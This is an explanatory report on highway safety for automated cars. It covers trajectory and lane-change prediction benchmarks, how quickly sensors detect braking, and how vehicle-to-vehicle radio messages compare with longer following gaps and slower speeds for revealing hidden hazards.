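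Deaths are too rare to show soon whether a fleet is safer than average. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet drives a given distance without a death, we can be 95% confident that its true death rate is below about 3 divided by that distance. A fleet would therefore need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than average. A thousand cars each driving 150 miles a day would take more than four and a half years to cover that distance, and far longer to cover it in fog.

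## Predicting what other vehicles will do: onboard sensors and radio messages

TTC extrapolates from the current gap and closing speed, so even with perfect measurements it fails when the car ahead brakes, a car in the next lane cuts in, or a hazard appears from behind another vehicle. An automated car can try to forecast these events from its sensor data, or it can receive information from other vehicles by radio.

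### Forecasting a vehicle's path

Recent forecasts mostly come from neural networks. A network takes the positions and speeds of a vehicle and its neighbours over the last two or three seconds and predicts where the vehicle will be over the next three to five seconds. Researchers train the networks on recorded traffic and test them on recordings left out of the training. Two common datasets are highD, which a drone filmed above six stretches of German motorway, and NGSIM, which covers two American highways.

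Chugh, Neumeier and Dorn (2025), in *X-TRACK*, tested a network on both. Ning, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *From Cues to Horizons*, tested a newer network on highD. The table gives the root-mean-square error, an average in which large errors count more than small ones.

| Seconds ahead | Ning and colleagues, highD | Chugh and colleagues, highD | Chugh and colleagues, NGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 m | 0.10 m | 0.68 m |
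| 2 | 0.08 m | 0.31 m | 1.78 m |
| 3 | 0.20 m | 0.71 m | 3.25 m |
| 4 | 0.51 m | 1.31 m | 4.80 m |
| 5 | 0.99 m | 2.16 m | 6.67 m |

An error of 0.7 metres after three seconds is small, since a car doing 120 km/h covers 100 metres in that time. The two highD columns do not show that the newer network is twice as good, because the same older network, tested in both studies, had an error at five seconds of 3.2 metres in one and 6.5 metres in the other. Chugh and colleagues' test was harder because they had selected equal shares of lane changes and lane-keeping. The errors on NGSIM are larger partly because its recordings are faulty and show some vehicles accelerating in ways no real car could.

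The drone also gives these networks an advantage because it sees every vehicle from above, including those a truck would hide from a car's own sensors, and measures their positions with less noise than a moving car can.

Hard braking is so rare on a motorway that a network could also have a low average error without predicting it at all. After three seconds of braking at 6 m/s², a car is 27 metres behind where constant speed would have taken it. Suppose a network predicted all other traffic perfectly but missed every such stop by 27 metres. If one sample in 1,450 contained a hard stop, the root-mean-square error would be only 0.71 metres, the same as in the table. If about one in 18,000 did, the error would be 0.20 metres.

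Ning and colleagues also tested their network on city driving that included crashes and near-crashes, recorded by sensors in the cars. The error was 3 metres at three seconds and 5 metres at four. City traffic is harder to predict anyway, so this doesn't isolate the effect of danger. In highD, they classed 0.16% of samples as within five seconds of a collision. The error at five seconds was 0.62 metres in those samples and 0.37 metres in samples without a collision ahead. Both figures understate the error a car would face, because they are based on the best of six predicted paths, and a car on the road can't know in advance which path will be best.

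They also tried basing the network's estimate of future danger on constant speed, as TTC does. On the city recordings, this made the forecasts slightly worse than leaving future danger out, with an error at five seconds of 2.56 metres instead of 2.51. When they based the estimate on the vehicles' true future positions, which would not be available in real driving, the error fell to 2.16 metres.

Some events give no sign in the data before they happen. *SAIL* (2026) reports that its network, though designed for rare situations, still failed when past movement gave no sign of a hidden obstacle or an abrupt stop. More training data would help with unusual driving that has visible warning signs, but crash data is hard to get. *Risk-Informed Diffusion Transformer for Long-Tail Trajectory Prediction in the Crash Scenario* (2025) covers only rear-end crashes on highways because so little crash data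 was available.

### Predicting a cut-in

Lane changes are easier to predict than sudden braking because they take several seconds and usually begin with a slight drift. Researchers often score these predictions with macro F1, which has a maximum of 1. It combines precision and recall for each of three outcomes (moving left, moving right and staying in lane) and averages the results, so that the rare lane changes count as much as staying in lane.

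*Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) reports a score on highD of 0.95 one second before the lane change and 0.89 three seconds before. On exiD, which was recorded at motorway entrances and exits, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.85. Drivers there may start to move over and then change their minds because a gap has closed. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) found a steeper decline on exiD, from 0.90 to 0.78. On highD, *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026) reports scores above 0.95 throughout the last three seconds.

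Accuracy is a misleading measure of lane-change prediction when few samples contain a lane change. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* reports at least 99% accuracy on the highD dataset, but a program that always predicted "no lane change" would score about 94%, because there were 29 samples without a lane change for every one left change and one right change.

The same imbalance produces false alarms on the road. *Probabilistic Risk Metric for Highway Driving Leveraging Multi-Modal Trajectory Predictions* (Wang, Alonso-Mora and Wang, 2022) reports that in about 97.5% of highD samples, the vehicle is still in its lane three seconds later. Suppose a predictor catches 95% of lane changes and wrongly predicts a lane change in 5% of the other samples. In 1,000 samples, it will catch about 24 of the 25 lane changes and raise about 49 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its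 alarms will be wrong.

That would be unacceptable for emergency braking but may be acceptable for slowing gently. Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h when another, travelling at 80 km/h, cuts in 15 metres ahead. If the faster car responds only when the other crosses the line, with a half-second delay, it has to brake at 6.5 m/s². If it responds 2.5 seconds earlier, it has to brake at only 1.7 m/s². A false alarm would then delay the passengers slightly and make the ride a little less comfortable.

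In *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026), a predictor identified one lane change 2.5 seconds before the vehicle changing lanes reached the marking. The automated car crashed when it braked without the prediction, 0.97 seconds before impact, but avoided the crash when the prediction let it start braking about 3.5 seconds before the expected impact. This result comes from a single scenario, though the paper cites earlier work with predictions 3 to 4 seconds ahead in other scenarios.

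Wang and colleagues simulated 400 cut-ins at different speeds, 85 of which ended in a crash. They compared TTC with a risk measure that combines the predicted probability of each manoeuvre, the probability of a collision and its likely severity. A TTC alarm set at 3 seconds missed 48 of the crashes and gave an average of 1.31 seconds of warning before the others. The new measure identified every case correctly and gave 3.43 seconds of warning. TTC did poorly partly because they calculated it only once both vehicles were in the same lane, which a two-dimensional TTC would not require.

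The simulation also made prediction easier than it would be on a real road. Every car that cut in started from the exact centre of its lane and moved over with the same smooth acceleration. In one run, the new measure would have triggered the brakes half a second after the movement began, when the car had shifted by about 3 centimetres. Real drivers wander more than that without changing lanes, so a real system would have to wait longer to distinguish a lane change from ordinary drift.

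Instead of forecasting what the other vehicle will do, software can assume the worst, which can guarantee safety but also causes false alarms. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches. The software first checks whether the car could avoid a collision even if the other vehicle behaved in the worst possible way. If the car could not, and only then, the software uses a neural network to estimate the probability of a crash. It spreads that estimate over a wider area when the other vehicle has recently moved unexpectedly.

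### When the car ahead brakes

A following car cannot reliably predict that the driver ahead will brake hard, so it has to detect the braking quickly. For example, two cars are travelling at 120 km/h when the leader starts to brake at 6 m/s². The leader is 1.8 metres wide, and the follower has the camera from the earlier example, with a focal length of 2,000 pixels.

At a starting gap of 50 metres, the leader's image grows by one pixel once the gap has shrunk by 0.68 metres, which takes about 0.5 seconds. At 100 metres, the gap has to shrink by 2.7 metres, which takes 0.95 seconds. In both cases, TTC is still about 17 seconds at that point, but if the follower does nothing, the cars will collide 3.6 seconds later for the 50-metre gap and 4.8 seconds later for the 100-metre gap.

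A camera can detect from the brake lights that the vehicle ahead is braking, without waiting for the vehicle's image to grow. The lights come on when the driver presses the pedal, and a camera running at 24 frames a second takes three frames in about a tenth of a second. *Investigating the Cognitive Response of Brake Lights in Initiating Braking Action* (2025) notes that human drivers can look at a brake light without registering that it is on. Software can check every frame. But ordinary brake lights look the same for gentle braking as for an emergency stop, so the camera still needs the growth of the image to tell them apart.

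Radar measures the change in speed directly. The closing speed reaches 1 metre per second after 0.17 seconds, which is ten times the smallest difference the radar described earlier can resolve. A V2V message can report that the leader is braking and how hard. If the leader sends ten messages a second, the next one leaves within a tenth of a second.

The last two columns of the table show how far the gap shrinks in total if the follower takes another half-second to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s².

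| Evidence of braking | Available after | Gap lost, starting at 50 m | Gap lost, starting at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image grows by one pixel | 0.5 s at 50 m, 0.95 s at 100 m | 19 m | 35 m |
| Brake lights | about 0.1 s | 8 m | 8 m |
| Radar | about 0.2 s | 9 m | 9 m |
| V2V message | up to 0.1 s, plus the radio delay | 8 m | 8 m |

The follower avoids the leader in every case. The camera is slower to detect braking at long distances, but the follower has more room there. At a gap of 10 metres, the leader's image grows by a pixel in a tenth of a second, and the follower would end up about 2.5 metres from the leader. These results depend on the follower's brakes being slightly better than the leader's, so they do not justify following at 10 metres. They show that V2V adds little when the follower can see the braking car. It saves a few metres compared with radar, and perhaps nothing compared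 with a camera whose software recognises brake lights well.

### When the vehicle ahead leaves the lane

The follower is now behind a truck, and both are doing 120 km/h. (Many trucks could not legally go that fast, but a tall van would block the view too.) A car has stopped in the lane ahead. The truck swerves out of the lane 50 metres before reaching the stopped car, and the follower sees the car for the first time. Ignoring the truck's length, the follower is then 50 metres plus its gap to the truck away from the stopped car. It responds after half a second and brakes at 7 m/s², so it needs 96 metres to stop.

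| Gap behind the truck | Time headway | Distance when the car appears | TTC | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0.9 s | 80 m | 2.4 s | Hits it at 54 km/h |
| 46 m | 1.4 s | 96 m | 2.9 s | Just stops |
| 67 m | 2.0 s | 117 m | 3.5 s | Stops with 21 m to spare |

On a wet road with braking at 4 m/s², even the follower with the 67-metre gap hits the stopped car at 63 km/h. It would have needed a gap of 106 metres to avoid the collision.

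Before the truck moved, the follower could compute a TTC only to the truck, and that TTC was infinite. Lidar would not have changed this, because it needs a line of sight, as a camera does. Radar sometimes picks up an echo that has passed beneath the vehicle in front, but a driver can't rely on it.

Once the stopped car is in view, the choice of sensor makes some difference. Suppose, on top of the half-second delay, a camera needs 0.2 seconds of frames to measure the approach and a lidar needs 0.1 seconds. From a gap of 30 metres, a car with a camera hits the stopped car at 64 km/h and one with lidar hits it at 59 km/h. Leaving 16 metres more behind the truck would help far more than changing the sensor.

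A radio message could warn the follower earlier. If the follower receives a message from the stopped car 300 metres away, it can stop by braking gently, at 2 m/s². The truck could also send a warning, because its sensors have a clear view. If it reported the stopped car from 150 metres away, the follower, 30 metres behind the truck, would have 180 metres to stop and would need to brake at 3.4 m/s².

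### From a radio message to a time-to-collision

The standard American message is the basic safety message. Choudhury, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Age of Information and Self Risk Assessment*, describe its main contents as the sender's position, speed and heading. It also has fields for acceleration, steering angle, brake status and the size of the vehicle. Europe's equivalent is the cooperative awareness message. A receiving car gets from such a message to a TTC in five steps:

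1. The sender takes its position from satellite navigation and its speed from its own instruments, and adds the time of measurement.
2. Its radio waits until the channel is free and broadcasts the message to everyone in range, usually every 100 milliseconds.
3. The receiver works out where the sender should be now, assuming that it has kept the same speed and heading since the measurement.
4. The receiver subtracts its own position and converts the result into a distance ahead and a distance to the side.
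5. If the sender is in the same lane, the receiver subtracts the parts of the two cars that lie between their reported positions and divides the remaining gap by the closing speed.

Suppose the sender is a stopped car and the centres of the two cars are 300 metres apart. If both cars are 4.5 metres long, the gap between them is 295.5 metres. At a closing speed of 33.3 metres per second, the TTC is 8.9 seconds.

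The closing speed is accurate, because each car knows its own speed well. Position is the weak point. Choudhury and colleagues express the resulting error as

error in TTC = position error ÷ closing speed

A position error of 2 metres changes TTC by only 0.06 seconds for the stopped car, but by 0.4 seconds at a closing speed of 5 metres per second. A sideways error of 2 metres is more serious, because it can make a car stopped on the hard shoulder appear to be in the traffic lane, or the reverse. A camera is much better than a radio at determining sideways position, provided that the car is in view.

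Assuming that a car holds a constant speed between messages causes little error as long as the messages keep arriving. A car braking at 6 m/s² is 3 centimetres from its predicted position after a tenth of a second, but 3 metres away after a full second. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that cars whose movements are hard to predict should send messages more often, and cars that drive steadily less often, since they all share the same channel. In their simulations, this reduced the number of dangerous errors by up to 40% compared with a fixed ten messages a second.

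Schoettle puts the range of V2V at about 500 metres, which a car at 120 km/h covers in 15 seconds. Researchers often assume a shorter range. *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (2026) uses 200 metres, which the same car covers in 6 seconds, though it also lets vehicles relay messages.

The radio delay is short. *Measurement-Based Performance Evaluation of SmartRSUs with Heterogeneous Antenna Architectures for V2X Communications* (2026) measured 1 to 4 milliseconds, depending on how the radio encoded the data. This was close to the best case, because the vehicle was parked beside the roadside unit. For a highway simulation, *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) allows 10 milliseconds to create an emergency message and sets a deadline of 100 milliseconds for sending it. A car at 120 km/h travels 3.7 metres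 in the full 110 milliseconds, which is less than it travels during most other parts of the response.

### What a message reveals about the future

Almost everything in a basic safety message is a measurement of the recent past. The receiver still has to extrapolate, as it does with radar, and the TTC it calculates assumes constant speed. If a driver is going to brake in one second, the messages won't show it until the driver presses the pedal.

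Some message fields give early signs of what a vehicle will do next. Brake status changes slightly before the speed does, and an indicator shows an intended lane change if the driver uses it. The American format also has an optional path prediction, but this is only the curve the car would follow if it kept turning as it is now. Unlike a human-driven car, an automated car has a planned path in its computer that it could send. This would give other vehicles real information about its intent, although the car will change its plan if something unexpected happens.

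V2V is therefore better at revealing events out of sight than at predicting what drivers will decide. For the receiving car, the result can resemble prediction. If a car three places ahead brakes, the driver directly in front will probably brake a second or two later. A car that receives the braking car's message can prepare before that driver reacts.

### Sharing what the sensors see

Some hazards, such as a stopped car without a radio or a tyre in the road, don't transmit messages. With sensor sharing, also called cooperative perception, a vehicle broadcasts a list of the objects its own cameras, radar or lidar have detected, so that other vehicles learn about some of the vehicles, pedestrians and other objects that don't transmit.

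Wang, de Veciana and colleagues (2018), in *Performance and Scaling of Collaborative Sensing and Networking for Automated Driving Applications*, modelled how much of its surroundings a car can see when other vehicles block its view. In a simulation of a six-lane freeway with sensors that reach 100 metres, a car in dense traffic saw less than 20% of the area within range. When one vehicle in five shared its sensor data, coverage rose from 20% to 80%. Coverage measures area, however, so a stopped car in the remaining 20% would still be hidden.

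Radio capacity limits how much data vehicles can share. Wang and colleagues cite requirements of up to 53 megabits per second for each vehicle, with a delay of no more than 100 milliseconds, for highly automated driving. Radios designed for basic safety messages typically carry about 6 megabits per second. A list of objects with their positions and speeds is much smaller than raw images or lidar scans, but the receiver then has to rely on the sender's interpretation of its sensor data. The reported position of each object also includes both the error in the sender's own position and the error in its measurement of the object.

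### Simulated tests of V2V braking

Most of the figures for V2V's benefits come from simulations. The clearest test of the braking chain is in *LAST-V2X* (2026), which simulates three cars on a straight road. The first car brakes hard, but the third cannot see it past the second and is too far away to receive its messages directly. Each condition had ten runs.

| Condition | Third car brakes after | Runs with a crash |
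|---|---|---|
| Second car passes the warning on | 1.49 s | 0 of 10 |
| Second car has V2V but does not pass the warning on | 3.52 s | 7 of 10 |
| Second car has no V2V | 4.21 s | 9 of 10 |

The relayed warning saved 2 seconds, and the smallest gap was 22.7 metres instead of 0.1. The second row is better than the third, probably because a second car with V2V brakes earlier, which the car behind can see. Even with the relay, the third car took 1.49 seconds to brake. Radio delays of a few milliseconds, or even a tenth of a second per message, explain only a small part of that. Ten runs without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 26%, so the result shows that the relay has a large benefit but not that it makes the situation safe.

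*CADET* (2026) tested two cars, with the leader in full view, at 20, 40 and 60 miles an hour (32, 64 and 97 km/h). When the leader sent a braking message, the follower did not crash at any of the simulated radio delays. With a camera alone, the follower came within 10 metres of the leader at the two higher speeds before it began to brake. But it had to wait for a remote server to analyse its camera images, a delay carmakers avoid by processing images in the car. The result therefore reflects remote computing more than cameras, and doesn't contradict the small advantage calculated above for a leader in plain view.

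Xie, Wu and colleagues' *V2V Communication-based AEB Validation in Traffic Accident Simulation Scenario* simulates a real crash from China in which a cargo truck hid a sand truck and an oncoming car from each other. The cargo truck turned right across the path of the sand truck, whose driver swerved into the opposite lane and hit the car, which was travelling at about 65 km/h. The researchers gave the simulated car emergency braking, first with radar and then with V2V messages from both trucks. The car still hit the sand truck in both cases, at 60.5 km/h with radar and 53.6 km/h with V2V.

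The benefit was small because, until the driver of the sand truck swerved, the truck's messages could only show it in its own lane. Both systems braked only if the TTC was below 1 second and the other vehicle was less than 2 metres to the side. In oncoming traffic, TTC drops below 1 second whenever two vehicles pass each other normally, so braking depended on the sideways distance. V2V gained 0.15 seconds through an extra rule that triggered braking for a truck that was less than 3 metres to the side and turned at more than 48 degrees. That much extra braking at 0.8 g takes off only about 4 km/h, so other differences between the two runs, such as brief braking for the cargo truck, must account for the rest of the benefit. A radar system with a similar rule might also have done better, though the cargo truck sometimes blocked the radar's view.

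V2V has more time to help with crossing traffic, because a vehicle approaching a blind junction is already on a collision course while it is out of sight. In the June 2026 preprint *V2V-Enhanced Collision Risk Prediction Beyond the Sensing Horizon Using Prefix-Based Temporal Modeling*, Leon Cachott, Assi and colleagues simulated two cars heading for the same junction, with a building on the corner. A neural network trained on 975 simulated encounters estimated the probability of a collision several times a second and gave a warning when it passed 50%.

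When the building hid the other car, the warning came 1.35 seconds later than at an open junction. When the hidden car broadcast its position, the network gave the warning about 2.3 seconds before the collision, instead of just under 1 second. V2V therefore let the network predict a collision with a hidden car as early as with a visible one, but no earlier.

This result comes from one scenario with simulated one-tenth-scale cars, whose top speeds averaged 3.75 metres per second, or 13.5 km/h. Leon Cachott and colleagues also assumed that messages arrived reliably and without significant delay. The 1.35 seconds depends on where the building stands and how fast the cars are going, so it cannot be applied to a motorway. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* also found a high benefit in simulations of crossings where something blocked the view.

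Fog hides vehicles too, but radio passes through it. *Vehicle Collision Prediction under Reduced Visibility Conditions* (Chen and Hsiung, 2018) describes a V2V system that forecasts the speeds of both cars. It forecasts further ahead when visibility is poor, because drivers take longer to react, and it allows for satellite positioning errors and message delay. In heavy fog, with 120 metres of visibility, the system warned the driver up to 4.5 seconds before a collision, compared with about 0.6 seconds for a method based on current TTC. The difference was smaller in congested traffic, where the system gave 1.9 seconds of warning and the TTC method gave 1.2.

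This test used real traffic from the NGSIM recordings, but the fog and the collision were hypothetical. In the faster of the two cases, the following driver changed lanes and overtook, and Chen and Hsiung assumed that the cars would have crashed if the driver had stayed in the lane. For the driver in the recording, who was about to overtake in clear weather, a warning 4.5 seconds earlier would have been a false alarm. The test therefore shows how early the system can give a warning, but not how often drivers would need one.

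### Evidence from the road

There is much less evidence from real vehicles. The radio measurements beside a roadside unit show that the equipment can be fast enough, but they did not involve any braking. *CooperDrive* (2026), which studies sensor sharing, includes a real-world deployment. Without shared data, the car did not respond to a hidden oncoming vehicle until it entered the area where the two could collide, and then stopped late and abruptly. When another vehicle shared the hidden one's path from the start, the car stopped early and smoothly. The paper also reports that its planning software's rate of violations fell from 18% to 2% once the software had information about hidden vehicles. These results support the basic idea, but they come from selected encounters and can't show how many crashes V2V would prevent in ordinary traffic.

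Unnecessary hard braking is dangerous, so carmakers have to show that the information used to trigger emergency braking meets strict safety requirements. According to *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025), the standard European messages for a vehicle's own state and for shared sensor data do not come with this assurance, so a car cannot use them to trigger emergency braking. It could still use them to warn the driver, slow down gently or point its own sensors to where the hidden car will appear.

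## Is vehicle-to-vehicle communication necessary?

A radio message can alert a car to a stopped vehicle behind a truck several seconds before any sensor on the car could detect it. That makes V2V useful, but some researchers go further and argue that automated cars can't be safe without it. For highways, the argument has four premises:

1. A car avoids a crash only if it knows about the hazard before the required TTC.
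2. Some hazards come into view later than that for any sensor that needs a line of sight.
3. V2V messages reveal those hazards in time.
4. Nothing else does so at an acceptable cost.

If all four are true, cars need V2V. Whether they need it also depends on the safety goal, because preventing every crash is a much higher standard than crashing less often than human drivers do.

This argument applies to a Waymo as much as to a camera-only Tesla, because lidar and radar can't be relied on to detect something behind a truck either.

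### Hazards that come into view too late

The premise about the required TTC is true almost by definition. But a car can lower its required TTC by slowing down, so a car that slows before a blind crest can handle a hazard it has not yet detected.

Some hazards also appear too late, as the stopped car did for the follower 30 metres behind the truck in the earlier example.

Shetty, Yu and colleagues (2020) make the fullest case for connected cars in *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity*. They assume the automated car's sensors are perfect and look for situations in which it still can't guarantee safety. In their main example, the car is waiting at traffic lights to turn left across oncoming traffic, and a line of vehicles waiting to turn the other way hides the lane it has to cross. Even a lidar a foot above the roof of an ordinary saloon can't see over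 an average pickup truck.

An oncoming driver first sees the turning car from 12 metres away. That driver can stop in time only if

speed² ≤ 2 × deceleration × (distance − speed × reaction time)

With a reaction time of 0.7 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², the highest safe speed is 27 km/h (17 mph). With a more typical reaction time of 1.5 seconds, it is 20 km/h. Traffic with a green light usually goes faster than either.

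Shetty and colleagues then ask whether the car could turn with an acceptable risk instead of a guarantee. As the upper limit, they take the crash rate at the San Francisco junction with the most crashes of this kind, about one in 70,000 turns. Earlier research found about 1,490 conflicts for every crash in such turns, so this limit allows a conflict in about 2% of turns. At 40 km/h, a conflict occurs if an oncoming car arrives within a window of about one second. To keep the chance of that below 2%, oncoming cars must arrive at least 48 seconds apart on average.

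The automated car doesn't know how often vehicles come down the lane, so it has to watch the lane to find out. To be wrong no more than once in 10,000 times, it would need to see the lane stay empty for 443 seconds, more than seven minutes. Shetty and colleagues conclude that waiting until the turn is safe enough would hold up traffic badly.

If the car accepted being wrong one time in 20 instead of one in 10,000, the wait would fall to 144 seconds, which is still too long at a busy junction. The car could also use records of traffic at that time of day instead of watching the traffic first. At rush hour, though, the records would probably show that cars come too often for it to turn at all. It could then choose a route without the turn, as the delivery company UPS does.

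Shetty and colleagues calculate a conflict probability of 1.3% to 1.6% for pedestrians behind other vehicles, given that the car can no longer stop by the time the pedestrian appears. This figure therefore does not measure how often such conflicts happen. Pedestrians don't carry V2V radios. The proposed remedies are a sensor at the crossing that warns approaching cars and, for the left turn, a sensor beside the oncoming lane, 56 metres before the junction. These examples therefore support communication with the roadside more than communication between vehicles.

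### What carries over to highways

Motorways have no left turns across oncoming traffic and very few pedestrians, but cars do have to merge onto them. Shetty and colleagues also studied merging, using NGSIM recordings of a Los Angeles freeway in the morning rush hour. The table compares the gap drivers merged into, measured from the vehicle ahead to the vehicle behind, with the gap an automated car would need. In the worst case, the vehicle ahead brakes to a stop while the one behind accelerates.

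| Time | Speed | Space drivers used | Space needed, worst case | Space needed if only the vehicle ahead brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:50–8:05 | 48 km/h | 43 m | 94 m | 52 m |
| 8:05–8:20 | 41 km/h | 36 m | 84 m | 46 m |
| 8:20–8:35 | 35 km/h | 27 m | 76 m | 41 m |

An automated car that required the worst-case space would rarely get onto this freeway. The problem is worse at higher speeds: at 100 km/h, the same formula gives about 165 metres, while the average spacing in a lane carrying 2,000 vehicles an hour is 50 metres.

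The worst case is extreme, however, because it assumes that the driver behind takes 2.5 seconds to react, accelerating hard the whole time and gaining 27 km/h, while another car pulls in just ahead. If that driver holds a steady speed and reacts in 1.5 seconds, the space needed falls to about 39, 35 and 32 metres in the three periods. Drivers left enough space in the first two periods but about 4 metres too little in the third.

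V2V would also help less with merging than the paper suggests. Shetty and colleagues say that connected vehicles could agree on who goes first instead of predicting each other's behavior, but they also assume that people are driving all the other vehicles. A radio can transmit the position of a person's car but can't guarantee that the driver will make room, so these agreements would need both cars to be automated.

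The hidden stopped car is the closest highway equivalent of the blocked left turn, but on the highway the automated car can keep moving and give itself more room by staying farther behind the truck. At the junction, it has to wait for the vehicles opposite to clear before it can see, which holds up traffic.

### Hazards that send no messages

A car without a radio doesn't transmit anything, and neither does a deer or a mattress in the road. A car that has just crashed may have lost power or its antenna.

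If a fraction p of vehicles is equipped, an equipped car can receive messages from a fraction p of the vehicles around it. The probability that two random cars are both equipped is p², so when p is 30%, only 9% of random pairs can use the system together. The benefit to the owner of an equipped car depends on p, while the effect on crashes between vehicles nationwide depends on p².

Sensor sharing improves the odds, because a hazard doesn't need a radio if another vehicle can see it. If three vehicles have a view of the hazard, the probability that at least one is equipped is

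1 − (1 − p)³

The last column of the table shows this probability, assuming that every equipped vehicle has good sensors and shares what they detect. This requires much more than sending basic safety messages.

| Equipped share | Probability that the stopped car transmits | Probability that two random cars are both equipped | Probability that at least one of three witnesses transmits |
|---|---|---|---|
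| 4% | 4% | 0.16% | 12% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 27% |
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 66% |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 94% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 99.9% |

The first row roughly matches new cars in China. In the first half of 2026, 4.03% of new passenger cars there had factory-fitted V2V, according to the Chinese newspaper report *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (范, 2026). The share of all cars on the road must be lower, because few older cars have it.

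Even a law requiring V2V in new cars would take years to have much effect. If every new car had V2V and new cars replaced 6% of the fleet each year, the equipped share would reach 30% after five years and 60% after ten. The first buyers would get almost nothing for their money, which makes V2V hard to sell. An executive at a Chinese V2V supplier told 范 that some carmakers don't want to install it because it helps sales less than a large screen does.

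### Lost, late and false messages

An equipped car's messages may not arrive. If half of them get through and the losses are independent, a receiver will miss ten in a row, a second's worth, about once in 1,000 times. Gaps that long are probably more common in practice, because losses tend to come in bursts. A truck that blocks one message will probably block the next, and a crowded channel usually stays crowded for more than one message.

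In *Distributed Algorithm for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections*, Savic, Schiller and Papatriantafilou (2017) deal with such bursts of lost messages at a junction without lights or signs, where two automated cars agree by radio which will go first. Until the exchange is complete, a car that is missing a message brakes enough to stop before the point where their paths cross, so lost messages delay the cars instead of causing a crash.

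This works because each car has already detected the other from at least one message. It can't protect a driver from a hidden stopped car whose messages have never got through. The receiving car can't distinguish that situation from an empty road, and it can't brake every time it receives nothing.

Late messages are most dangerous when vehicles use V2V to drive very close together. *Analyzing Inter-Vehicle Collision Predictions during Emergency Braking with Automated Vehicles* (Gorospe, Hasan and colleagues, 2023) simulated lines of 7 to 12 vehicles making emergency stops from 80 and 100 km/h, with gaps of 3 to 8 metres in the tightest formation. The leader sends a warning and tells the others to wait a set time before braking, so that they all brake together. If a message takes much longer than that to arrive, the vehicles may still collide. At 100 km/h, a vehicle that starts braking a tenth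 of a second after the one in front loses 2.8 metres of a 3-metre gap.

Messages can also be false. To prevent forgery, the sender adds a digital signature computed from the message and a secret key. The receiver checks the signature with the matching public key, which comes in a certificate from an authority it trusts. The check fails if someone has altered the message or the sender lacks a valid key. Cars change certificates regularly so that they are harder to track by their messages.

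A valid signature shows that an authorised radio sent the message, but not that the contents are true. A car with a faulty satellite receiver will sign the wrong position, and so will one that a hacker controls. Receiving cars therefore also check whether a message is plausible. If a car reports a speed of 30 metres per second but its reported position moves 10 metres in a tenth of a second, the speed and position can't both be right. If it reports being 60 metres ahead on an open road where the receiving car's camera and radar detect nothing, the receiving car should probably ignore the message.

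V2V is most useful when it reports a vehicle hidden from the receiver's sensors, but the receiver can't use those sensors to check such a message. The receiver can instead look for a second message from another car or respond in a way that does little harm if the message is false.

Gentle braking is often enough. In the truck example, the follower might receive a message when it is 300 metres from the stopped car. After half a second, it starts to slow at 1 m/s², while the truck continues at 120 km/h. When the truck swerves away, the follower is travelling at 98 km/h and is 99 metres from the stopped car. Its own sensors can now detect the car, and on a dry road it can stop with about 32 metres to spare. If the message was false, the passengers have lost a few seconds.

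Because of these weaknesses, most designs use V2V to supplement sensors. *Aiding Autonomous Vehicles with Fault-tolerant V2V Communication* (Savic, Schiller and Papatriantafilou, 2017) describes a design in which sensors handle all basic driving and V2V takes over when it can get cars through a junction faster. The car goes back to its sensors after a set number of lost messages. Both of these junction designs assume that nobody sends malicious messages. In a 2023 Federal Register notice, NHTSA also described V2V as separate from or complementary to on-board sensors.

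### Longer gaps, lower speeds and other warnings

The weakest premise in the argument that vehicle-to-vehicle communication is necessary is that nothing else reveals hidden hazards in time at an acceptable cost. A car doesn't need early warning of a hazard if it has left enough room to stop once the hazard appears.

If the truck swerves 50 metres before the stopped car, the gap between the follower and the truck plus 50 metres must be at least the follower's stopping distance. The next table gives the shortest gap that meets this condition, and the number of vehicles a lane could carry each hour if all were 4.5 metres long and kept that gap.

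| Speed and road | Distance needed to stop | Gap needed behind the truck | Vehicles per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h, dry | 96 m | 46 m | 2,380 |
| 120 km/h, wet | 156 m | 106 m | 1,090 |
| 100 km/h, wet | 110 m | 60 m | 1,550 |
| 80 km/h, wet | 73 m | 23 m | 2,910 |

On a dry road the drawback is small. A gap of 46 metres at 120 km/h is a headway of 1.4 seconds, which is within the range of averages in Loulizi and colleagues' recordings. On a wet road, keeping the same speed would more than halve the number of vehicles the lane could carry. Slowing to 80 km/h would avoid that, but a 10-kilometre trip would take 7.5 minutes instead of 5. If the truck leaves the lane only 25 metres before the stopped car, every gap has to be 25 metres longer.

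Other drivers tend to move into a long gap. A car that keeps a 46-metre gap and drops back after each cut-in loses about 50 metres, or 1.5 seconds, each time. With one cut-in a minute, its average speed would fall by 3 km/h, which most passengers would not notice. The more serious problem is that the car is too close to the vehicle ahead while it drops back, so it has less protection in busy traffic.

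Better sensors help only a little. For example, a lidar on top of a truck's cab can see over cars, but usually not over another truck.

Hazard alerts over mobile phone networks are a closer substitute for V2V. A car or driver reports the hazard to a server, which alerts vehicles heading towards it. Phones can receive these alerts, so they can reach many drivers whose cars have no V2V radio. However, they are slower than V2V messages. If an alert takes 5 seconds to arrive, a car at 120 km/h travels 167 metres before receiving it. That delay makes little difference to a car 2 kilometres away, but it is too long for vehicles just behind one that has stopped suddenly. The alerts also depend on network coverage and on a car or driver reporting the hazard first.

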